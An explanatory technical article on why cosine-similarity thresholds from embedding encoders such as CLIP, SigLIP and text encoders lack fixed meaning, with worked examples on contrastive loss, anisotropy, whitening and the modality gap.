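# Turning embedding similarity scores into reliable yes-or-no decisions

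## What does a similarity threshold decide?

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model called an encoder assigns to a text or image so that items with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. Engineers use embeddings to search by meaning instead of by shared words, and very often to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether two documents are the same, whether a photograph contains a dog, or whether an answer agrees with a reference. They usually compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors and accept the pair as a match if the score reaches a fixed threshold. This is fast, since comparing two stored vectors takes only a few hundred multiplications, but its reliability depends on what the score means. Developers train encoders to score likelier matches above less likely ones, but this training doesn't give a particular score, such as 0.8, a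 fixed meaning.

### From two items to one number

Write $a$ and $b$ for the embeddings of two items. Their cosine similarity, or cosine for short, is their dot product divided by their two lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Dividing the dot product by both vectors' lengths is the same as scaling each vector to length one first, so only direction affects the result. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

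Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, such as the 384 or 768 in the six text encoders that Tacheny (2026) compared in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The vectors a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (12, −5) have lengths 5, 5 and 13. The dot product of a and b is 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing it by the product of their lengths gives a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96. For a and c, the dot product is 36 − 20 = 16 and the cosine is 16/65, or about 0.25. For b and c, the dot product is 48 − 15 = 33 and the cosine is 33/65, or about 0.51. With a threshold of 0.8, a and b match and c matches neither. Doubling a to (6, 8) leaves the cosines and matches unchanged, because a's length and its dot products both double.

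Most current encoders are trained contrastively, a method that *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes as the dominant recipe for sentence and retrieval embeddings. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of paired items together and pushes those of unpaired items apart. The standard example for images and text is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image and text encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in their case) and computes the cosine of every image with every text, giving an N × N grid in which only N entries belong to true pairs. For each image, the procedure divides the N cosines by a small number, the temperature, and turns the results into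 probabilities that sum to one. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is large when the true text has a low probability. The same calculation is then done for each text across all the images.

A small temperature turns small differences in cosine similarity into large differences in probability. If the true text's cosine is 0.1 higher than a rival's, the true text is about four times as probable at a temperature of 0.07, where CLIP's training began, and about 22,000 times as probable at 0.01, the lowest value the training allowed. The probabilities depend only on the differences between cosines, so raising every cosine in the grid by the same amount would not change the probabilities or the loss.

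CLIP is five years old and still the usual reference point. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) describes it as arguably the most successful encoder pair for comparing language with images. Google's SigLIP2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, both tested in *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026), have two encoders and one shared space, like CLIP.

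### Four everyday decisions

Large collections of training data hold many near-copies of the same screenshot or web page, and an exact comparison of files misses them. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SieveIVF*, describe how Tencent looks for them in the data for its Hunyuan models. Given a query embedding $q$ and a threshold $\tau$, the candidate duplicates are

$$R(q,\tau)=\{x : \mathrm{sim}(q,x)\ge\tau\}$$

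An item whose similarity to the query is below $\tau$ cannot count as a duplicate, however high it ranks among the query's neighbours. Four collections of ten million images share one embedding representation, but after sampling each collection, the engineers chose thresholds of 0.85 for web pages, 0.90 for science and engineering pages, and 0.93 for both tables and scene images. The pipeline then joins the surviving pairs into groups, which can put two items in the same group even if their similarity is below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the vector a from the example above matches b, and b matches c, so all three are grouped together, although a and c have a cosine of only 0.25.

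Other teams have used quite different thresholds to find near-duplicates. *GSM-SEM* (2026), a benchmark, filters its entries at 0.85 and justifies the number as established practice. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) measured how cosine similarity related to duplication in 128,408 pairs, each made up of a programming-contest problem and a training text. Fewer than 1% of pairs below a cosine of about 0.35 were duplicates, and the practical threshold was between 0.5 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.85 would have missed every duplicate scoring between 0.6 and 0.85 on that task.

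A semantic cache saves money by reusing a language model's earlier answers. In an example from *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025), one user has asked "Which city is Canada's capital?" and another now asks "What is the capital of Canada?". The cache embeds the new question, finds the nearest stored question and compares their cosine similarity with the threshold. If the similarity is at or above the threshold, the user gets the stored answer. Otherwise, the language model runs and the cache stores the new answer. Setting the threshold too low gives users answers to other questions, while setting it too high means paying the model for answers the cache already holds. Many systems use a preset threshold such as 0.8. In 45,000 samples from a classification benchmark, Schroeder and colleagues found that the scores of correct and incorrect reuses overlapped heavily, so moving a single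 threshold mostly trades one error for the other.

Detecting a concept in an image works the same way, by comparing the image's embedding with the embedding of a word or phrase. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin et al., 2025) calls this similarity, the CLIP score, "a standard tool" for detecting concepts. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, compares each finished picture's embedding with 17 fixed embeddings of sensitive concepts, each with its own threshold, and blacks out the picture if any cosine similarity exceeds its threshold (*DiffGuard*, 2024).

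The scores here are much lower than in the text examples. Kazmierczak and colleagues scored ImageNet photographs for object parts, such as a paw, using cosines multiplied by 100. The average was 19.35 when the part was visible, 19.18 when the photograph showed the right class but the part was missing, and 14.82 when it showed another class that lacks the part. A cosine threshold of 0.8 would therefore never find anything. A threshold of 17 on this scale would separate the two classes of object fairly well, but would do almost nothing to separate a visible paw from a hidden one.

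The last use is marking, where a researcher counts a model's free-form answer as correct if it is similar enough to a reference answer. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on measuring uncertainty in generated text. Eleven judged correctness by some form of semantic similarity; one of these accepted answers above 0.7, and another used 0.5 together with a test of word overlap. Of the 61 papers that used automatic marking of any sort, only 14 checked it against human judgement. Software libraries also come with default thresholds. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) lists 0.8 for grading answers and 0.95 for discarding redundant documents.

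### Ten pairs, worked by hand

Suppose an encoder has scored ten pairs, and a person has checked which are real matches. The scores are invented to keep the arithmetic short. The last column will matter later.

| Pair | Cosine | Real match? | Cosine + 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.68 | yes | 0.98 |
| B | 0.61 | yes | 0.91 |
| C | 0.57 | no | 0.87 |
| D | 0.52 | yes | 0.82 |
| E | 0.44 | no | 0.74 |
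| F | 0.39 | yes | 0.69 |
| G | 0.31 | no | 0.61 |
| H | 0.26 | no | 0.56 |
| I | 0.18 | no | 0.48 |
| J | 0.12 | no | 0.42 |

Four of the ten pairs are real matches, so the base rate, the share of all pairs that are real matches, is 0.4. Put the threshold at 0.50 and the system accepts A, B, C and D. It has found three of the four matches, which makes the true positive rate 3/4. It has also accepted one of the six non-matches, a false positive rate of 1/6. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are real matches, here 3/4 again, though only by coincidence. Moving the threshold gives:

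| Threshold | Pairs accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | none | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.60 | A–B | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | A–D | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | A–F | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | A–H | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | all ten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Lowering the threshold either raises the first two rates or leaves them unchanged. Precision usually falls as the threshold drops, and it equals the base rate once the system accepts everything. The best row depends on how serious each kind of error is. The 0.60 row might suit a cache that gives medical information, and the 0.35 row might suit a first pass that hands candidates to a human reviewer.

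Precision also depends on the base rate in a way the two other rates do not. With $\pi$ for the base rate,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Keep the encoder and the threshold of 0.50, but let only one pair in a hundred be a real match. Among 10,000 pairs there are then 100 matches, of which the system accepts 75, and 9,900 non-matches, of which it accepts 1,650. Precision drops from 75% to about 4%. Changes of this kind are easy to meet in practice. In Tencent's data, the table and scene collections share both an encoder and a threshold of 0.93, but Hu and colleagues found that 91% of queries in the scene collection had no neighbour above the threshold, against 30% in the table collection.

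AUROC measures how well scores separate matches from non-matches without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random match scores above a random non-match, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table allows 4 × 6 = 24 comparisons of a match with a non-match. A and B each score above all six non-matches, D scores above five and F above four, so the AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and 0.875 is also the area under that curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls.

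### Order and value

Adding 0.3 to every score, as in the table's last column, doesn't change the order of the pairs, so all 24 comparisons come out as before and the AUROC is still 0.875. But a threshold of 0.50 now accepts eight pairs instead of four, which raises the false positive rate from 0.17 to 0.67 and lowers precision from 0.75 to 0.50. To get the old decisions back, someone has to know about the shift and move the threshold to 0.80, which accepted no pairs on the original scores.

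An encoder can rank pairs correctly without its scores having a fixed meaning, such that 0.8 is high whichever encoder produced it, and the reverse is also possible. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it doesn't change when a strictly increasing map $g$ stretches or bends the scale. Tacheny points out that such a map leaves every ranking intact, and that filtering keeps the same pairs if $g(\tau)$ replaces the threshold $\tau$.

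Some tasks need only the order of the scores. CLIP classifies a photograph by embedding the name of every candidate class and picking the one with the highest cosine similarity to the photograph, so a shift common to all the scores doesn't change the result. *A-VERT* (Aguirre, Caso and colleagues, 2025) grades answers in a similar way. Comparing an answer only with the reference would require a non-arbitrary threshold, so *A-VERT* also compares it with known wrong answers and accepts it if it is closer to the right one. This method requires a list of wrong answers, which isn't available to a cache or to a filter that must be able to report that a picture contains none of its concepts.

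Ranking matches above non-matches within each query does not guarantee that a single threshold can separate them across queries. Suppose that for one query the true match scores 0.6 and a non-match scores 0.5, while for another the true match scores 0.3 and a non-match scores 0.2. Both rankings are correct, but any threshold low enough to accept the match at 0.3 also accepts the non-match at 0.5.

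Widely used encoders can rank pairs about equally well but give them very different scores. Tacheny used six common text encoders to score 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The encoders' rank correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.813 to 0.864, where 1 is complete agreement. At a threshold of 0.8, however, all-mpnet-base-v2 accepted 17.5% of the pairs, while gte-base, which had the better rank correlation of the two, accepted 84.5%. People had rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If those pairs are the real matches, precision was 73.4% for all-mpnet-base-v2 and 29.0% for gte-base, barely above the 24.5% that would result from accepting every pair. These figures imply true positive rates of roughly 52% and 100%, and false positive rates of roughly 6% and 79%, respectively.

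## Why does the same cosine mean different things in different text models?

Encoders that rank texts about equally well can differ this much in their scores because contrastive training controls the gaps between scores much more tightly than their overall level.

### What the contrastive loss leaves open

Take a batch of $N$ true pairs, each made up of a query and a text. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine of query $i$ with text $j$, so that $s_{ii}$ belongs to a true pair, and let $T$ be the temperature. The usual contrastive loss, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out for images and texts, is

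$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/T}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/T}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/T}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/T}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability that the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities summing to one, gives to the true text for query $i$. The second is the probability of the true query for text $i$. Adding a constant $c$ to every cosine multiplies every exponential by $e^{c/T}$, and this factor cancels between the top and bottom of each fraction. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_{ii}/T}$ shows what remains:

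$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/T}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/T}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-(s_{ii}-s_{ij})/T}\Big)$$

Only the true pair's lead over each rival appears in this expression.

At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.1 gives the true text odds of 22,000 to 1 against a single rival, but a batch contains many rivals. With 32,767 of them, as in CLIP's training, a lead of 0.1 over every one gives the true text a probability of 40%, and a lead of 0.15 gives it 99%. An encoder can therefore bring the loss close to zero with all its scores inside a band 0.15 wide, whether that band runs from 0.70 to 0.85 or from 0 to 0.15. At a temperature of 0.07, reaching 99% would require a lead of 1.05. Since no cosine exceeds 1, the rivals would have to score −0.05 or lower, so the scores could not all be high.

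Giving every embedding a shared component is one way to build a high band. Start with embeddings $u$ of length one, shrink each by a factor of $\sqrt{1-m}$, and add one extra coordinate that equals $\sqrt{m}$ for every item. The new embeddings $v$ also have length one, and their cosines are

$$\cos(v,v')=m+(1-m)\cos(u,u')$$

With $m=0.7$, the cosine of a non-match rises from 0 to 0.70 and that of a match rises from 0.5 to 0.85, but the ranking of pairs stays the same. At a temperature of 0.01 and the same batch size, the loss rises from practically zero to about 0.01, so training does very little to reduce $m$. Untrained networks already place their outputs in a narrow cone, and training with a low-temperature loss may leave part of that cone in place.

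### What SigLIP's bias adds

SigLIP, an image-text model from Google, uses a different loss. Zhai and colleagues replaced the choice among all the texts in a batch with a separate yes-or-no question for every pair. Their model computes a score $t\,s_{ij}+b$, where the multiplier $t$ does the work of $1/T$ and $b$ is a bias, and training adjusts both. The loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

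where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other.

The bias prevents the large corrections that an imbalance between matches and non-matches would otherwise cause at the start of training. A batch of 16,384 pairs contains 16,384 matches and about 268 million non-matches. Zhai and colleagues started $t$ at 10 and $b$ at −10, which gives a pair with a cosine of 0 an output of about 1 in 22,000, near the true share of matches, 1 in 16,384. In a smaller test, leaving out the bias lowered ImageNet accuracy from 63.0% to 62.0%.

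Adding $c$ to every cosine now changes the loss unless $b$ also falls by $tc$. The level of SigLIP's cosines can therefore still differ between training runs, but each trained model's $t$ and $b$ can be used to locate it, since the output is 0.5 where the cosine equals $-b/t$.

In *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) showed that the sigmoid loss can reach zero only if one threshold separates all the true pairs from all the others, whereas the softmax loss, applied in only one direction, can reach zero with a different threshold for each query, even when no single threshold works for all of them. Real training doesn't reach zero, but Bangachev and colleagues found that one SigLIP model came close to having a single separating threshold on ImageNet.

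Can SigLIP's outputs be read as probabilities? In the ideal case they can, though the probability refers to the mix of pairs in training. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2026) shows that a perfectly trained SigLIP would give an image $x$ and a text $y$ the output

$$\sigma(t\,s+b)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)+\nu\,p(y)}$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the text given the image, $p(y)$ is its probability overall, and $\nu$ is the number of non-matches per match in training. With a batch of 16,384, $\nu$ is 16,383. An output of 1% then means that the text is about 165 times as likely with this image as it is in general. In a collection where half the pairs are matches, and where the non-matches are as random as those in training, the probability of a match would be 99.4%. Moving to that base rate amounts to adding the natural logarithm of 16,383, about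 9.7, to $b$. An experiment by Zhai and colleagues points the same way: when they dropped non-matches from the batches, the learned bias and the scores both rose.

Actual models can fall well short of the ideal. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* also reports tests on ten small artificial problems with known answers. The ratios estimated with the softmax loss explained more than 99% of the variation in the true ratios on every problem, while those estimated with the sigmoid loss explained from 9% to 99%. *Language as a Label* (2025), a study of posture recognition from scarce data, found that SigLIP was less well calibrated than two softmax-trained models when choosing from a fixed list of labels.

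Low outputs have also puzzled SigLIP's users. In *Very flat output?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, Moghrua complained that the "probabilities" were almost all zero. Another user tried four animal names on a photograph, and the highest output was 0.000044, for "a cat". The label "a catfood box" then got 0.351 on the same picture. A commenter who presumably worked on the model, since they refer to "our official SigLIP colab", replied that SigLIP is not calibrated and advised adjusting the bias on data representative of the task.

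### Anisotropy and the floor under unrelated texts

Anisotropy is the crowding of embeddings into a few directions. Its effect on the average cosine follows from a short calculation. Draw two items independently from the same collection, let $a$ and $b$ be their embeddings scaled to length one, and let $\mu$ be the mean of all such embeddings. Because the draws are independent,

$$\mathbb{E}[a\cdot b]=\mathbb{E}[a]\cdot\mathbb{E}[b]=\|\mu\|^2$$

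Suppose half the items have the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and half have (0.8, −0.6). The mean is (0.8, 0), and its squared length, 0.64, equals the average cosine between two random items. Two random items have the same embedding half the time, with a cosine of 1, and different embeddings the other half, with a cosine of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so the average is 0.64. In the construction with the shared component, if the original embeddings $u$ average to zero, the squared length of the new mean is $m$. With an encoder that has $m=0.7$, unrelated texts therefore have a cosine of about 0.7 on average.

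Researchers first noticed this floor in language models that had not been trained to compare texts. According to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), Ethayarajh found in 2019 that vectors from the early language models BERT and GPT-2 sit in a narrow cone, which makes even unrelated texts look similar. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel traced much of the problem to a few "rogue" dimensions with oversized values, which dominate the cosine and hide the information in the other dimensions.

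Parupudi measured both the floor and the dominance of single dimensions in 19 text encoders, with between 22 million and 7 billion parameters. Eight of them show the range:

| Encoder | Trained to compare texts? | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | no | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 0.572 | 15.0% |
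| Multilingual BERT | no | 0.445 | 0.5% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | yes | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| E5-large | yes | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large | yes | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | yes | 0.016 | 0.3% |

A threshold of 0.6 would be strict for all-mpnet-base. For E5-large it lies below the score of an average random pair.

An encoder can be high on one of the last two columns and low on the other. A shared component raises every cosine, while a coordinate with a large variance distorts cosines because it differs from item to item. Suppose the first coordinate is 10 for some items and −10 for others, while the second is 1 or −1. Every cosine is then close to 1 or −1, and the second coordinate hardly matters. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. The average over random pairs can still be zero, because the positive and negative values cancel.

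An encoder such as E5-large can have a high cosine floor and still rank pairs well. Its embeddings share a large component, but the differences between them, which determine the ranking, are spread over many directions. Qwen2.5-7B has a lower floor, but a single coordinate holds 15% of its variance and interferes with the ranking.

### Does another similarity measure help?

If a few directions dominate the cosine, a measure less sensitive to large coordinates might rank pairs better. Parupudi tested this with 19 measures with no parameters to fit, including the cosine, on seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated or labelled. Parupudi judged the measures mainly by their Spearman rank correlation with those ratings and labels. Nine encoders were crowded, meaning that one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, and ten were well spread.

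On the crowded encoders, the best alternative measure beat the cosine by 0.055 on average, compared with 0.001 on the well-spread ones. Picking the best of several measures each time inflates these averages a little, but a single measure, which compares the rank order of the two embeddings' coordinates, gained 0.053 on the crowded encoders. Comparing ranks works because even an enormous coordinate counts only as the highest rank. Measures that add up absolute differences without squaring them also did better than the cosine.

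Training doesn't seem to explain the result, although most encoders trained to compare texts were well spread and most plain language models were crowded. Alternatives to cosine improved results for E5-Mistral-7B, which is crowded despite such training, but not for multilingual BERT, which is well spread without it. Size doesn't explain the pattern either, since Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067 and SFR-Embedding-Mistral only 0.004, though both have 7 billion parameters. The share of variance in the largest coordinate is a better guide to ranking trouble than the average cosine of random pairs. Across all 19 encoders, its linear correlation with the gain was 0.95 (0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case), compared with 0.69 for the average cosine.

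Parupudi then removed the dominant directions, using a method that Mu and Viswanath published in 2018. The method finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most and deletes each embedding's component along them. On the crowded encoders, deleting ten dominant directions raised the cosine's average correlation with the human labels from 0.324 to 0.417 and removed 87% of the alternatives' advantage. Deleting ten random directions removed only 10% of that advantage, so it is hard to attribute the recovery to having fewer dimensions, though the dominant directions may have contained more than the crowding. On the well-spread encoders, deleting the ten dominant directions lowered the cosine's correlation by 0.014, because those directions carry useful information in these encoders.

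Switching from cosine to another measure has little practical benefit for someone setting a threshold. Most encoders normally used to compare texts produce well-spread embeddings, and for these, cosine already ranks pairs as well as any of the alternatives. Another measure's scores wouldn't have a ready-made meaning either. Parupudi found large differences in how closely the measures' raw values tracked the labels, but fitting an increasing curve to each measure's scores shrank those differences about twentyfold.

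A single encoder can also need different thresholds for different inputs. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, with expert labels for whether the word means the same in both. They compared BERT's embeddings of the word in its two contexts, using a cosine threshold of 0.8 tuned on the training pairs. For the most frequent tenth of words, the experts judged that 54% of pairs had the same meaning, but only 25% passed the threshold. BERT's embeddings of a frequent word are scattered over a wider region than those of a rare one, which probably lowers their cosines. A simple correction for word frequency helped little on a second dataset, where adding frequency to a linear prediction of human ratings raised the variance explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%. These are word embeddings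 from an old model, and the effect may differ in size for current sentence encoders.

### When rescaling makes the cosine arbitrary

A stronger criticism of the cosine came from researchers at Netflix. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that for some models the cosine between two items can be almost anything, even though the model's predictions are fixed. The models in question are linear recommenders. A matrix $X$ records which users chose which of $p$ items, and training looks for two matrices $A$ and $B$, each with $p$ rows and $k$ columns, such that $XAB^\top$ approximates $X$. The rows of $XA$ are the users' embeddings, the rows of $B$ are the items' embeddings, and the dot product of a user with an item predicts the user's interest. One common training objective is

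$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X-XAB^\top\|_F^2+\lambda\|AB^\top\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. The second term is a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the model from fitting the data too closely, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Both terms depend on $A$ and $B$ only through the product $AB^\top$. Now choose any diagonal matrix $D$ with no zeros on its diagonal, and replace $A$ by $AD$ and $B$ by $BD^{-1}$. The new product is

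$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top=ADD^{-1}B^\top=AB^\top$$

so the predictions and the objective stay exactly as they were. The item embeddings have changed, however, because $D^{-1}$ has stretched some of their coordinates and shrunk others. Their cosines change with them. A made-up example with one user and two items shows how far they can move:

| Diagonal of $D$ | User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predicted interest | Cosine of the items |
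| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1 | (2/3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1/3 | (2, 1/3) | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

All three rows describe the same recommender. With a threshold of 0.8, the items match in one row but not in the other two, and the data provide no basis for choosing among the rows. Steck and colleagues also found an extreme case in which $k$ equals $p$ and one choice of $D$ makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

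The problem depends on the regulariser. The penalty $\lambda(\|XA\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2)$ penalises the size of the user embeddings and the item embeddings separately, so stretching one and shrinking the other to compensate changes the total penalty. The solution is then unique up to a rotation, and rotations don't change cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those unique cosines are the best measure of similarity. For deep models, they only say they expect similar or larger problems.

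Very little of the argument about $D$ applies to encoders trained on the cosine itself. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, points out that contrastive training scales embeddings to length one before computing the loss, so stretching a coordinate generally changes the cosines and therefore the loss. The formal proof has a gap, because some special sets of embeddings keep length one after a rescaling. For example, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ keep length one if the first coordinate is multiplied by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$, yet their cosine goes from 0 to 0.5. Such exceptions disappear when many items point in varied directions, so the conclusion holds for practical encoders.

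Scaling embeddings to length one during training prevents the arbitrary stretching, but it doesn't fix the overall level of the cosines. The embeddings with the shared component also have length one, and they raise the cosine of a match from 0.5 to 0.85 with almost no increase in the loss. Bouhsine therefore goes too far in concluding that the cosines of encoders trained this way "reflect genuine semantic relationships", if that means their values can be taken at face value.

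The original warning does apply to anyone who takes vectors from a model trained for something else and computes their cosines, even if the vectors are first scaled to length one. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that any invertible linear map preserves the information in a set of embeddings while changing their cosines. Nastase and Merlo (2025) found something similar in practice in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*. They embedded each sentence in two ways, by averaging the vectors of its tokens (words or pieces of words) and by taking the vector of a special summary token. In the language models Electra and DeBERTa, the two embeddings were almost at right angles but performed about equally well on a large set of linguistic tests. In RoBERTa, they were close together but performed very differently.

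### Centring and whitening

Centring subtracts the mean embedding $\mu$ from every embedding to remove the shared component, then scales the results back to length one. In the construction with $m=0.7$, where the original embeddings average to zero, this restores the original cosines exactly, so 0.70 goes back to 0 and 0.85 to 0.5. Real embeddings don't all have the same amount of the shared component, so centring can also change how some pairs rank by cosine.

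Centring does not help with a coordinate that swings between −10 and 10, because its mean is already zero. Whitening also corrects for this difference in scale. After centring, it rotates the embeddings so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation so that they all have a variance of 1. This division is a rescaling by a diagonal matrix, much like the $D$ of Steck and colleagues, but the variances in the data determine it. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, report, based on earlier work, that whitening generally improves embeddings.

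Whitening also has drawbacks. It gives directions with little variance as much weight as those with a lot, which amplifies noise if the minor directions contain mostly noise, and it reduces the weight of the leading directions even where they are informative. The loss of 0.014 that Parupudi measured on well-spread encoders came from deleting the leading directions outright, which is harsher than whitening, but the result suggests that encoders already trained to compare texts have less to gain. Whitening also requires more estimates than centring. For an encoder with 768 dimensions, centring takes 768 averages, while whitening also takes 295,296 variances and covariances, from a sample that resembles the texts the system will handle. Stored embeddings and new queries must go through the same transformation, and an old threshold no longer applies afterwards.

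Even then, whitened cosines from two encoders aren't on the same scale. Yamagiwa and colleagues derived that, for whitened embeddings of length one in $d$ dimensions, the product of two random embeddings' values on a single coordinate has a standard deviation of $1/d$, and they confirmed this on 300-dimensional word embeddings. A cosine is the sum of $d$ such products, so random cosines have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.058 in 300 dimensions and 0.036 in 768. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore about 3.5 standard deviations above the average for random pairs in 300 dimensions and about 5.5 in 768.

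## Why do image-text scores sit in their own narrow range?

On average, CLIP gives a photograph and its correct caption a lower cosine similarity than two unrelated captions. This happens because CLIP puts image embeddings in one region of the shared space and text embeddings in another, a separation called the modality gap. An image and a text therefore stay some distance apart however well they match.

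The scores of matched and mismatched pairs also lie close together. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports an average score of 30.48 for matched pairs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. That score is the cosine divided by the temperature, so at CLIP's final temperature of 0.01 it corresponds to a cosine of about 0.30. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.178 for 22,200 mismatched pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.044. Its matched pairs averaged 1.48 standard deviations higher, or about 0.243. All the pictures showed construction hazards, so even a wrong description partly fitted its picture, which probably narrowed the difference. Kazmierczak and colleagues' averages for object parts are in a similar range.

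A CLIP threshold therefore has to fall within a band little more than 0.1 wide. This band doesn't apply to SigLIP, because SigLIP's bias term can offset a shift in all its cosine similarities.

### Two cones, 0.82 apart

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* and traced its origin to the shape of each encoder's output. They took 5,000 embeddings from each of three trained networks and computed the cosine of every pair within a network. The average was 0.56 for a ResNet (an image classifier), 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder, and even the lowest cosines were above zero. Each network confines its outputs to a narrow cone, as BERT and GPT-2 do, which they call the cone effect. A ResNet with random weights had an average cosine of 0.99, so training doesn't create the cone. Random noise as input also produced a cone.

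The cone effect comes mainly from the nonlinear steps between a network's layers. One common step, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but ReLU turns them into (1, 1) and (1, 0), which have a cosine of 0.71. A deep network repeats such steps many times. Liang and colleagues proved that a wide random layer followed by ReLU will very probably raise the cosine of two vectors, unless they are already close. Random networks without nonlinear steps showed little cone effect.

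The cone's direction depends on the network's random starting weights. The same network, initialized 25 times, put the same data into 25 distinct cones. CLIP's image and text encoders have separate starting weights, so their embeddings begin in different places. This would happen even if both encoders received the same images.

In the trained CLIP, the centres of the two regions, meaning the average image embedding $\mu_I$ and the average text embedding $\mu_T$, were still 0.82 apart. This distance goes a long way towards explaining the range of the scores. The squared lengths of the two centres are again the average cosines among images and among texts, and $\mu_I\cdot\mu_T$ is the average cosine of a random image with a random text. Expanding the squared distance gives

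$$\|\mu_I-\mu_T\|^2=\|\mu_I\|^2+\|\mu_T\|^2-2\,\mu_I\cdot\mu_T$$

Substituting 0.67 (the square of 0.82) on the left and 0.47 and 0.51 on the right gives a $\mu_I\cdot\mu_T$ of about 0.15, not far from the 0.178 measured on the construction pictures.

The distance between the image and caption centres also limits the scores of matched pairs. For embeddings of length one, the cosine equals 1 minus half the squared distance. The average squared distance between images and their captions can't be smaller than the squared distance between the two centres, which is 0.67, so the average cosine of matched pairs can't exceed 1 − 0.67/2, or about 0.66. The gap between the centres therefore accounts for about half of the shortfall from 1 to the 0.30 measured on COCO, and the rest comes from differences between images and their captions in other directions.

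### Why training leaves the gap open

The contrastive loss would be lowest if every image had the same embedding as its caption. To find out why training doesn't reach that point, Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's embeddings of 5,000 COCO images and captions towards each other, rescaled them to length one and recomputed the loss. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. This rise gradually disappeared at higher temperatures. Similarly, when CLIP was fine-tuned at six temperatures, 0.1 and 1 greatly reduced or closed the gap, while low temperatures did not. The shift experiment moved all the images together and all the captions together, so it can't rule out a better arrangement that training would reach by moving items individually.

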